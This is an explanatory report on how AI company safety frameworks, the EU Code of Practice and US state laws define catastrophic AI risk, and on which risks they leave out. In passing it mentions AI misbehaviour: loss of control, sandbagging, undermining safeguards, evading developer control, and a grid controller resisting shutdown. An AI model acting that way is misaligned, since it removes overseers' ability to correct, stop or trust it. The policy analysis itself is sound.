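# Risks left off the standard catastrophic AI risk list and the case for including them

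## What is on the standard list of catastrophic AI risks, and what is missing?

Catastrophic AI risks are ways in which advanced artificial intelligence could cause harm on the scale of a major disaster or worse. Since 2023, AI companies, the European Union and some US states have listed which of these risks developers should watch for, and their lists are similar. Almost all include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattack, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI model. Some add harmful manipulation, the use of AI to distort what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe and do. These categories make up the standard list. Other large harms that people fear from AI, such as a small group using it to take unchecked power, are mentioned in the same documents only as examples or in vague terms,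 or are left out.

### What a listed risk sets in motion

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A general-purpose model can do tasks as different as writing software and answering questions about virology, so its developer cannot list all its uses and check each one. Developers of frontier models publish company safety frameworks, policies that set out which severe risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a given level of ability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by GovAI, a research centre for AI governance. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of such policies.

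There is no agreement on how much harm makes an event a catastrophe. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, sets the threshold at severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. It cites the British National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term for much larger harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". California's legislators wrote casualty and damage figures into law. An AI-caused blackout that killed two thousand people would be a catastrophe under the British definition but probably not under Anthropic's.

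Listing a risk matters because it can commit a developer to specific safeguards and regular reporting. Anthropic, for instance, sets a threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which a model crosses if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. For models that cross it, the company commits to run classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, control who gets exemptions from them, pay outsiders who find ways around them, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) against theft. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers each threat in its policy.

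OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, sets two risk levels. A model at the "High" level stays unreleased until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and at the "Critical" level the safeguards must be in place while the model is still under development. These thresholds can affect what the company does. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It gave this as one of two reasons why strengthening its monitoring and containment throughout training was urgent; the other was a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. A risk without a threshold has no such trigger. For example, a model could become far better at searching a population's messages for signs of dissent without crossing a threshold in either company's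 framework.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours in urgent cases, as eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* described the bill. A developer that signs the EU's code of practice must write scenarios for each risk it identifies, run model evaluations, and define measurable tiers of danger, including at least one its model has not yet reached. In most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators.

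Developers may still address risks that are off the list. The Frontier Model Forum points out that many have broader risk policies, and that the frameworks are an extra layer for the most severe cases. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that it studies political bias, child safety and effects on jobs elsewhere, and thinks it will build better safeguards by concentrating on a few threats than by "spreading ourselves thin". That is reasonable, but a research programme on jobs or bias cannot hold up a model's release the way a crossed threshold can.

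### Three versions of the list

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report identifies three domains on which developers were reaching consensus. The first is CBRN threats, since AI could lower the barriers to weapons of mass destruction. The second is advanced cyber threats, which cover help with finding vulnerabilities and attacking critical infrastructure. The third is "advanced autonomous behavior", which covers models that pursue goals nobody gave them and models that automate AI research too fast for governance to keep up. The consensus is loose, since the Forum says only that each member's framework includes risks from at least two of the three domains. According to METR's survey, Meta's framework covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

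The EU's version is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (the EU Code), published on 10 July 2025. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, regarded the chapter as the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting gave OpenAI's o3 as an example, in a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The chapter deals with what the Act calls "systemic risk", a large-scale risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and can spread through everything built on them.

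Appendix 1.4 of the Code sets out four "specified systemic risks", which every signatory must assess for every model the chapter covers:

- **CBRN:** risks from enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear "attacks or accidents", including by lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors.
- **Loss of control:** the danger that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model.
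- **Cyber offence:** risks from enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", among them attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the use of a model for "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", where the targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

Some borderline cases depend on the list's exact wording. The CBRN entry includes accidents, but the cyber entry covers only attacks, so a power grid failure counts under it only if someone caused it deliberately. The manipulation entry lists damage to democracy and exploitation based on protected characteristics, such as race or sex, as possible results of manipulation. It therefore doesn't cover a model that sorts job applicants by race without persuading anyone.

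Under California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve a model doing at least one of three things: (1) giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon; (2) acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or (3) evading the control of its developer or user. Manipulation is not a separate category. The statute also exempts lawful federal government activity, which has some importance for surveillance.

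### Changes in 2026

The large developers have rewritten parts of their frameworks since METR's survey, and two of them now keep two lists. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the new legal requirements. It covers exactly the four risks specified in the EU Code: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

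Anthropic's two lists differ more. In February 2026 the company replaced its policy with a "comprehensive rewrite" (Anthropic, 2026), and the version in force since July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems (systems with goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research and development. There is no threshold for radiological weapons, nuclear weapons or cyber operations, the last of which METR had found among the threats in the earlier version 2.2. All three are in the separate framework that Anthropic published to comply with SB 53, alongside sabotage and loss of control. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found it odd to leave cyber risk out of the core threats. He understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thought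 that in practice the company had to deal with them.

METR's survey lists CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine learning research and misalignment as Google DeepMind's risk categories. Future AGI (2026), a software vendor, says an April 2026 update added lower capability levels to give earlier warning and left the categories much the same. A vendor's blog is weak evidence, but nothing in this one suggests that the list grew.

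The 2026 revisions rearranged items within the standard list. The closest any of them came to adding a new subject was Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which covers fields where fast progress could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". This is close to concentration of power, in which a small group gains control over a state, an economy or AI itself that others can no longer check. Anthropic's recommendations for this threshold include controls strong enough to stop even a company's own chief executive from getting around its rules on using the models. But these recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to commit to them unilaterally. For now, it tests only for the automation of AI research. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for legislation prioritized biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research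 that could accelerate or amplify those three.

Anthropic looks for people who use Claude to spy on others and acts when it finds them, but surveillance is not on its list of catastrophic risks. Its report on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 names surveillance as one of seven areas of misuse, alongside scams and influence operations (Anthropic, 2026). Yet the company has no threshold at which a model would be too good at surveillance to release without extra safeguards.

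Of the risks left off the standard list, discrimination has gained the most acceptance in company frameworks. In METR's survey, the chipmaker NVIDIA includes "unlawful discrimination at-scale" among its potential frontier risks, and the Canadian developer Cohere includes outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. METR notes that these two frameworks emphasise risks in particular domains and do not look solely at catastrophe, so their example may not apply to the other ten frameworks in the survey.

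### The second tier

The EU Code also mentions risks beyond the four it specifies. Appendix 1.1 sets out five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. It then gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile their own list of risks. These include major accidents, "risks from concentration of power", and risks to critical infrastructure, non-discrimination, privacy, democratic processes, economic security and the environment.

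A signatory compiles a list of risks from the five types and the examples, analyses the nature and sources of each, and decides which are systemic risks stemming from its model. This sorting does not apply to the four specified risks, which every signatory must assess. If a signatory identifies another systemic risk, such as concentration of power, the Code requires the same scenarios, tiers and evaluations as for a specified risk. But the signatory can also consider concentration of power, judge in good faith that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, and assess it no further, which it cannot do for a specified risk such as cyber offence. It must still explain to the EU's AI Office how it identified its risks.

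METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer that wants to follow the Code, shows how easily the examples can be lost. In the August 2025 version, the section on identifying risks repeated several of them, including concentration of power and critical infrastructure. In the November version, that section has the five broad types and the four specified risks but none of the examples. METR does not present the template as its ideal, and no company has to follow it. Still, a developer who filled it in would have to go back to the Code to find the words "concentration of power".

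According to the law firm BCLP's summary, the Code also requires developers to report to the AI Office within two days if their model causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This duty applies only after the disruption has happened, and does not require anyone to test for such accidents beforehand.

"Second tier" is the right name for risks that a policy names but does not require developers to assess in full. "Omitted" is better kept for risks, such as mass surveillance, that no policy names, even if general wording could be stretched to cover them. The EU Code has an example about privacy and the protection of personal data, but a company could satisfy it by considering leaks from its training data without considering a state that reads everybody's messages.

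Gradual disempowerment is the clearest omission. In this scenario, people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their labour and judgement, without any single takeover. The Code's definition of loss of control does not cover this, because it concerns whether humans can direct or shut down a model. People might keep that ability over every model and still lose their influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists sudden and gradual loss of control separately among six commonly discussed catastrophic risks. It also includes environmental and geopolitical risk alongside the familiar CBRN and cyber offence.

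The table shows the status of five risks that could be added to the list. The company column combines METR's December 2025 survey with the 2026 documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Candidate | Company frameworks | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | General wording: "global balance of power" at Anthropic | Second tier, by name | Absent |
| Mass surveillance | Absent; Anthropic polices it as ordinary misuse | General wording on privacy and personal data | Absent; exemption for lawful federal activity |
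| Gradual disempowerment | Absent | General wording on "society as a whole" | Absent |
| Accidents in critical infrastructure | Absent, except where an attacker causes the damage | Second tier, by name; duty to report serious disruption | Absent by name; covered only if the model evades control or acts unsupervised in a way that would be a listed crime |
| Large-scale discrimination | By name at NVIDIA and Cohere; absent elsewhere | Second tier, by name | Absent |

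## What tests must a risk pass to be listed?

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the EU Code each contain tests that a risk must pass before a policy lists it. The tests overlap, though they were written for different purposes. The Forum was describing what its members already do, OpenAI was deciding what to measure before it releases a model, and the Code's drafters had to apply a definition in a statute.

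### The Forum's four features

The Frontier Model Forum considers company safety frameworks most valuable for risks that share four features:

1. Heightened marginal risk. Marginal risk is what a model adds beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible. A model that enables low-skilled people to build chemical weapons adds a great deal, because only well-resourced states could do so before.
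2. Severity and scale. The harm could be large enough to meet the Forum's definition of a catastrophe.
3. Credibility. There is a believable path from the model to extreme harm. Even an unlikely path can count, but developers have little historical evidence to go on and should avoid becoming "overly speculative".
4. Velocity and irreversibility. The harm could be instantaneous, or impossible to reverse once something triggers it. Such risks tend to give too little warning for developers to react.

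The Forum's general reason for the four tests is that they identify risks grave enough to justify unusual measures, such as limiting a model's release or stopping its development. It recommends them as a "useful means" of deciding whether a newly identified risk belongs in a framework, which is weaker than requiring every risk to pass them.

The Forum also argues that different jurisdictions generally acknowledge these risks and that some already fall under international law, while culture may shape how people see other AI risks. In its view, this universality also makes the risks suitable for the methods of safety engineering: technical risk assessment, defined thresholds and tests of whether safeguards work. The argument has some merit, since engineers need to agree on what counts as failure before they can set a threshold for it. But it doesn't fully match the Forum's list. The Forum includes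 the risks of autonomous AI behaviour even though it calls them "entirely novel" and says they lack established assessment frameworks. Racial discrimination is not among its domains, although international law prohibits it.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has a stricter version, which drew in part on Meta's framework. It tracks a capability, with thresholds and required safeguards, only if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

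1. Plausible. OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm.
2. Measurable. It can build or adopt evaluations of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. Severe. A plausible scenario ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new. Without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator. The suggested baseline is the tools available in 2021.
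5. Instantaneous or irremediable. Once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the criteria identify capabilities for which the company should prepare in advance. This also requires measurement, because a threshold is useful only if a test can show that a model has crossed it. OpenAI set its bar for economic damage high, at about ten times the Forum's, so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

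OpenAI can designate a capability as a Research Category if it fails the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI develops threat models and evaluations for these categories. In April 2025 they were nuclear and radiological capabilities, long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test). None of the five candidates for inclusion was among them.

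OpenAI covered persuasion in the first version of its framework but dropped it from the second. It said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Mowshowitz accepted that much of the problem needs a response from society, but thought OpenAI still had some responsibility for it. He pointed to the first version's Critical threshold, which described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act against their own interests. It is hard to see how a model that could produce such content would fail a test of severity.

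A year later, the law brought manipulation back into OpenAI's policies through its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework has detailed capability tiers for the other three risks specified in the EU Code, but none yet for manipulation. OpenAI says it is still "in the early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation, and believes that monitoring after release addresses many of these risks better than testing beforehand.

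The five criteria appear to have stayed the same through 2026, although OpenAI has begun to revise the Preparedness Framework, which contains them. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. The announced aims were to bring safeguards together across training and deployment and to better reflect the abilities and surroundings of future models, neither of which concerns the choice of risks to track. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 framework as the basis for the rating. OpenAI's later publications concern other matters. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, gives guidelines for structured arguments that a training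 run is safe, and *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers safeguards at each stage of a model's life.

### The EU Code's characteristics

The European Commission's Code divides its tests into essential and contributing characteristics. It includes the three essential ones because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk requires them. A risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the businesses that supply, adapt and use a model. Under the Act, the impact can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm of any of the Code's five broad types, including harm to fundamental rights, so it can be significant even if no one dies.

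The six contributing characteristics help signatories judge a risk, but a risk need not have them all:

- it grows with a model's capabilities;
- it grows with a model's reach;
- it can materialise fast enough to outpace efforts to contain it;
- it can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions;
- it is permanent, or takes extraordinary effort, resources or time to reverse;
- a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm.

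A slow harm thus has one less factor in its favour but can still be listed. The Code is also less strict than OpenAI about measurement. It invokes the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, and it recommends extrapolating from current adoption rates and research trends when identifying risks.

The drafters based the four specified risks only partly on these characteristics. They also took "international approaches" into account, as the AI Act required. Agreement elsewhere therefore helped shape the European list, much as agreement between jurisdictions supports the Forum's.

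### What each test removes

The Forum and OpenAI both accept harms that are fast *or* irreversible. Speed is thought to matter because a society can notice and correct a slow harm, whereas an engineered pandemic leaves no time. Gradual disempowerment would build up over years, but it passes on this wording if it is as hard to undo as people fear. It fits less well with the Forum's explanation that such risks give too little warning, since a process lasting decades could give plenty. The test clearly excludes only harms that are both slow and repairable. The harm from a biased hiring model may be one, since the model's owner can withdraw it and a court can order compensation, although some of the people it rejected will never find out why.

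The marginal risk test excludes harms to which AI adds nothing, because withholding a model protects nobody if a search engine would do just as well. A harm can be older than AI and still pass. Nerve gas and computer viruses are listed because AI may change who can use them, how widely and at what cost, all of which count under OpenAI's "net new" criterion. Surveillance passes by the same reasoning if a model lets a dozen officials read messages that once needed thousands of readers. The case for listing discrimination is weaker. One model used by many employers could repeat the same bias at all of them, but discrimination was already widespread without AI.

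Whether a risk counts as new also depends on the baseline. Under OpenAI's 2021 baseline, a risk is still "net new" even after rival models make it common. In discussing thresholds for releasing a model, the Frontier Model Forum warns that comparing each new model with those already available can produce "risk creep", in which each model adds little risk but the total keeps rising. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

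The EU's capability test excludes harms that come from wide use of unremarkable models. A mediocre model that screens ten million job applications may do more damage than a brilliant one that screens a hundred. In a power station, a less capable model may even be more dangerous than a more capable one. The European Commission's Code lists discriminatory bias, unreliable performance and the number of users as possible sources of systemic risk, but the risk itself must still be specific to the most advanced capabilities. How strictly to read "specific" is legally disputed, and the answer matters most for discrimination.

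OpenAI measures severity by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage in dollars. A population under permanent surveillance might lose a great deal of freedom with little increase in any of these.

Requiring risks to be measurable makes it harder to list harms that depend on who controls a model. An evaluation can show whether a model can help a novice make a toxin, but not whether a president will use it to replace officials who would have refused an illegal order. Measurability may not explain the whole list, but it has practical value because test results can trigger safeguards. After test results and expert assessments disclosed in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) raised the alarm about Astra, the company required monitoring whenever the model ran with access to tools. No comparable test result could have triggered safeguards against concentration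 of power.

### The risks against the tests

The table applies the tests to the four listed risks and the five candidates. "Severe" uses OpenAI's definition, and only OpenAI requires measurability. The two columns on the right are from the EU Code, with market impact and spread combined. A question mark shows an answer on which reasonable readers could disagree.

| Risk | Severe | Credible pathway | Adds to existing tools | Fast or irreversible | Measurable | Specific to top capabilities | Affects EU market at scale |
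|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Biological and chemical: yes; nuclear and radiological: not yet | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | AI self-improvement: yes; other routes: not yet | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? | No? | Not yet | Yes | Yes |
| Concentration of power | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? | No? | Yes? | Yes? |
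| Mass surveillance | No? | Yes? | Yes? | No? | Yes? | No? | Yes? |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes? | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | No? | Yes? | Yes? |
| Accidents in critical infrastructure | Yes? | Yes? | No? | Yes | No? | No? | Yes? |
| Large-scale discrimination | No? | Yes | No? | No? | Yes? | No? | Yes? |

The listed risks get a "yes" in the EU columns because the Code treats them as systemic for every model it covers. The candidates have far more question marks, partly because nobody has done comparable work on them. Some of these cells could easily change. Surveillance gets a "no" on irreversibility because governments have dismantled surveillance systems before, but a system that identified every opponent early might stop anyone from organising to dismantle it. Infrastructure accidents get a "no" on measurability because OpenAI's criterion concerns capabilities, and an accident usually comes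 from a model's failure to do something well. Testing reliability in a particular power station might work better.

Cyberattack is the only risk that passes every test without qualification. Harmful manipulation does worse on the tests than concentration of power, yet the EU requires a full assessment of manipulation and leaves concentration of power to each signatory's judgement. OpenAI used its criteria to exclude nuclear weapons and most routes to loss of control from its tracked categories, although both are on the standard list. The tests therefore cannot fully explain the list. They give some grounds for leaving out discrimination, which fails the most tests, but much weaker grounds for leaving out concentration of power or gradual disempowerment.

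### Large harms and harms a developer can act on

The number of tests a candidate risk fails would be a poor way to rank it, because the tests measure different things. Severity and the EU's test of market impact measure the size of a harm. So does irreversibility, since a permanent harm is worse than a temporary one. Credibility measures likelihood, which any estimate of expected harm should include.

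The measurability and capability tests concern whether a developer can find the danger by examining its model. Speed determines how much time there would be to respond, but the harm is just as large if ten thousand people die over ten years as in a day. Marginal risk does measure the size of the harm, but only the part AI contributes, and it also indicates whether holding back a model would help. Mass surveillance could fail the capability test, and gradual disempowerment could fail the measurability test, but both could still do more damage than a cyberattack.

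A danger that no test of the model can find may still be worth listing in a company safety framework, because frameworks have safeguards besides delaying or restricting a model. OpenAI includes manipulation in its legal framework, for example, even though it leaves much of the work on that risk to monitoring after release. It could treat surveillance similarly, by finding and cutting off customers who feed private messages into its models in bulk. Gradual disempowerment is harder to address. If it came about through millions of individually sensible decisions to let AI do a job, there would be no misuse to detect, and most of the available remedies would belong to governments.

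## What do the casualty and damage thresholds in US laws cover?

OpenAI can change the figures in its severity criterion whenever it likes, but California, New York and Illinois have written figures into law. All three states treat a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident in which an AI model does one of three listed things. Harm that happens any other way doesn't qualify, however large it is.

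Summaries tend to omit this second condition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for the state's legislators in September, opens by describing catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and gives the full definition later.

### SB 53, clause by clause

The archive copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk". A developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, must threaten to "materially contribute" to harm above one of the two figures. That harm must arise from a single incident involving the model doing at least one of the following:

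- **Route A, weapons help:** giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- **Route B, unsupervised crime:** committing, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- **Route C, evading control:** escaping the control of its developer or user.

For this purpose, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A model trained with fewer operations falls outside this definition whatever damage it does, although the law's whistleblower chapter has a parallel definition that covers any general-purpose model from the same developers.

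The statute doesn't define "materially contribute". On an ordinary reading, the model need not be the only cause or even the main one. If a terrorist releases a pathogen, the terrorist is the main cause of the deaths, but a model that solved the hardest step in making the pathogen has also contributed materially. Correcting the spelling in the terrorist's notes would not be a material contribution. Under one of the law's exclusions, harm caused by a larger software system that includes a model counts only if the model itself contributed materially. Another exclusion, a version of the marginal risk test, covers information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

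"Single incident" is not defined either. One release of a virus that kills people for months is most naturally a single incident. It is less clear how many incidents there are when a model breaks into 200 hospitals over a summer, or steals $20 from each of 100 million accounts. If each theft is a separate incident, none comes near the $1 billion threshold, even though the thefts total $2 billion. Cumulative harm, which builds up from many small or slow effects, generally does not meet the single-incident requirement.

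Property can be "tangible or intangible", so burnt-out transformers count and stolen money probably does too. A separate clause excludes falls in the value of equity, such as company shares. The law leaves open whether lost business counts. A week-long blackout might cost a region several billion dollars in output while causing very little physical damage, and a developer could argue that most of the loss was not a loss of property.

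The last exclusion is for "lawful activity of the federal government". It doesn't mention state governments, city police forces, foreign governments or companies acting for themselves, and it doesn't cover federal agencies when they break the law. Its most obvious use is for military and intelligence work. For example, without this exclusion, Route B would apply if a federal agency lawfully let AI agents carry out a destructive cyberattack abroad without supervision. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer.

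The definition of catastrophic risk determines most of what the law requires. A large developer's published framework must cover catastrophic risks, and so must the assessments it summarises when it releases a model. Some incident-reporting rules are broader. If a developer loses control of a model and one person is hurt, it must tell the state, even though the harm is far below the casualty threshold of 50.

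### Six scenarios

The table shows how the text of SB 53 applies to six harms that AI might cause, assuming in each case that a frontier model contributed materially to the harm.

| Scenario | Harm above either figure? | Single incident? | Named route? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novice uses a model to make and release an engineered pathogen | Yes | Yes | Route A | Covered |
| A faulty AI controller causes a grid failure that kills hundreds | Yes | Yes | None, unless the model evades control | Not covered |
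| A model wrongly denies people benefits for years | Possibly, in total | No | None | Not covered |
| A government agency runs a lawful surveillance programme | No | No | None | Not covered |
| A small group uses AI to seize power, with few deaths | No | Possibly | None, if people direct the models | Not covered |
| AI trading systems crash the stock market | No, if the losses are in shares | Yes | None, unless the model commits unsupervised fraud | Not covered |

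The pathogen easily qualifies, but under Route A the statute refers to a biological *weapon*. If a well-meaning laboratory used a model to modify a virus and then accidentally leaked it, it might be hard to show that the virus was a weapon, and the deaths could fall outside the law. The EU Code's entry on CBRN risks, by contrast, expressly includes accidents.

The grid failure meets the numerical threshold and the single-incident rule, but it fits none of the routes. A controller that misreads a sensor and shuts down the wrong substation isn't attacking anyone. Murder in California requires malice, and misreading a sensor is unlikely to qualify. Route B doesn't include manslaughter, the usual charge when carelessness kills. The several hundred deaths might still count under Route C if the controller had resisted its operators' attempts to switch it off.

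Wrongful benefit denials would probably not be covered, for two reasons. Suppose a model rejects valid claims for disability payments over five years, and more than 50 people become seriously ill because they can't pay for treatment. Each denial is a separate decision, so a court would have to stretch the term to call them all one incident. The harm would also have to involve a kind of conduct the law lists, and withholding money that an agency owes someone is not obviously theft, especially when nobody intended it.

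SB 53 would not cover the surveillance programme even without its exemption for lawful federal activity. Reading people's messages neither injures them nor damages their property in the required sense, and it isn't on the list of routes. A state police force could run the same programme without the exemption, and SB 53 still wouldn't apply.

A deadlier version of the coup could also fall outside these laws. Suppose soldiers loyal to the plotters kill 500 people while AI models run their logistics and intercept their opponents' calls. The death toll is now high enough, but the models are obeying their users, so they haven't evaded control, and people are supervising them throughout. The laws would cover this coup only if the plotters used a CBRN weapon or let the models attack on their own. If a president led the coup, the federal exemption would depend on whether the president's orders were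 lawful, which is what the two sides would be fighting over.

A stock market crash could wipe out trillions of dollars, more than a thousand times the legal threshold, but the equity clause would exclude the whole loss. It would not exclude losses on bonds or bank deposits, which it doesn't mention. To be covered, though, the crash would still have to fit one of the routes, and careless trading is not a listed crime. If an unsupervised model tricked investors into handing over $2 billion in cash, that would probably be covered, because Route B includes "theft by false pretense".

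### What earlier versions would have covered

Two months before it passed, SB 53 had a higher casualty threshold, of more than 100 people, but was broader in most other respects, according to the same committee's analysis of the July 2025 text, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Harm could arise from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would probably have covered the case of the 200 hospitals. A model counted as dangerous if it could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The clause on crimes covered any serious or violent felony committed with "limited" human intervention.

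After the change to the cyber wording, California's final definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step while it shuts down a hospital network, and 60 patients die, the law appears not to treat this as a catastrophe, even though cyberattack is on almost every version of the standard list. The lower casualty threshold did widen the definition, but only for harms caused in one of the ways the law lists.

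According to the committee's September analysis, amendments narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, including by adding exemptions for public information, lost equity and lawful federal activity. Even so, the July text would not have covered the five omitted risks much better. The benefit denials might have counted as a course of conduct, but that text also required a listed "dangerous capability", and denying benefits was not one.

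SB 1047, the broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, is a more useful comparison. Its definition of "critical harm" also began with specific routes to harm: CBRN weapons that cause mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or crimes by models under limited human oversight that cause either mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. A fourth clause covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

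This was close to a catch-all clause, which covers serious harms that a list doesn't name. It didn't specify how the harm had to happen, only that the model had caused or materially enabled it. A grid failure that killed hundreds would very likely have qualified. But the clause was limited to public safety and security, and courts often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as those before them. Discriminatory hiring and wrongful benefit denials would have been hard to fit under it. The coup is a less clear case. Seizing a government is surely a harm to public security, but a court would have had to decide whether losing a democracy is comparable to losing several hundred lives, and the bill gave no guidance on that. SB 1047 therefore had a catch-all for accidents and attacks, but at best a partial one for political and social harms.

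Open wording also had more serious consequences in SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies had good reason to want to know what the ban covered. In SB 53, California dropped both the open clause and the ban that had made it worrying. SB 53 mostly requires companies to describe what they do about risk.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

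New York's law now uses California's definition. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and then replaced the text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The replacement text in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same figures, routes and exclusions as SB 53, including the clause on equity. It will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official statute page, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The two states' laws differ mainly in enforcement. New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, where California allows 15 days, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million.

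Illinois was the third state to enact such a law. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version that passed its first chamber, repeats the definition with the same three exclusions and adds yearly independent audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the framework and audit duties follow a year later. The firm thinks the three states have created "a de facto national compliance standard". Developers can prepare one framework for all three states, but the three laws also share the same gaps. Their agreement is weak evidence that anyone considered each gap separately.

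The 22 July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) kept California's figures, the single-incident rule and the exemption for lawful federal activity, but made two changes to Route A. It added "cyber" weapons to the CBRN list, which would again cover some attacks directed by people, and it replaced "expert-level" help with help that isn't publicly available. It also required developers to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that the government would therefore see a great deal but could act only on large events. The commentary interprets the reporting rule as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment.

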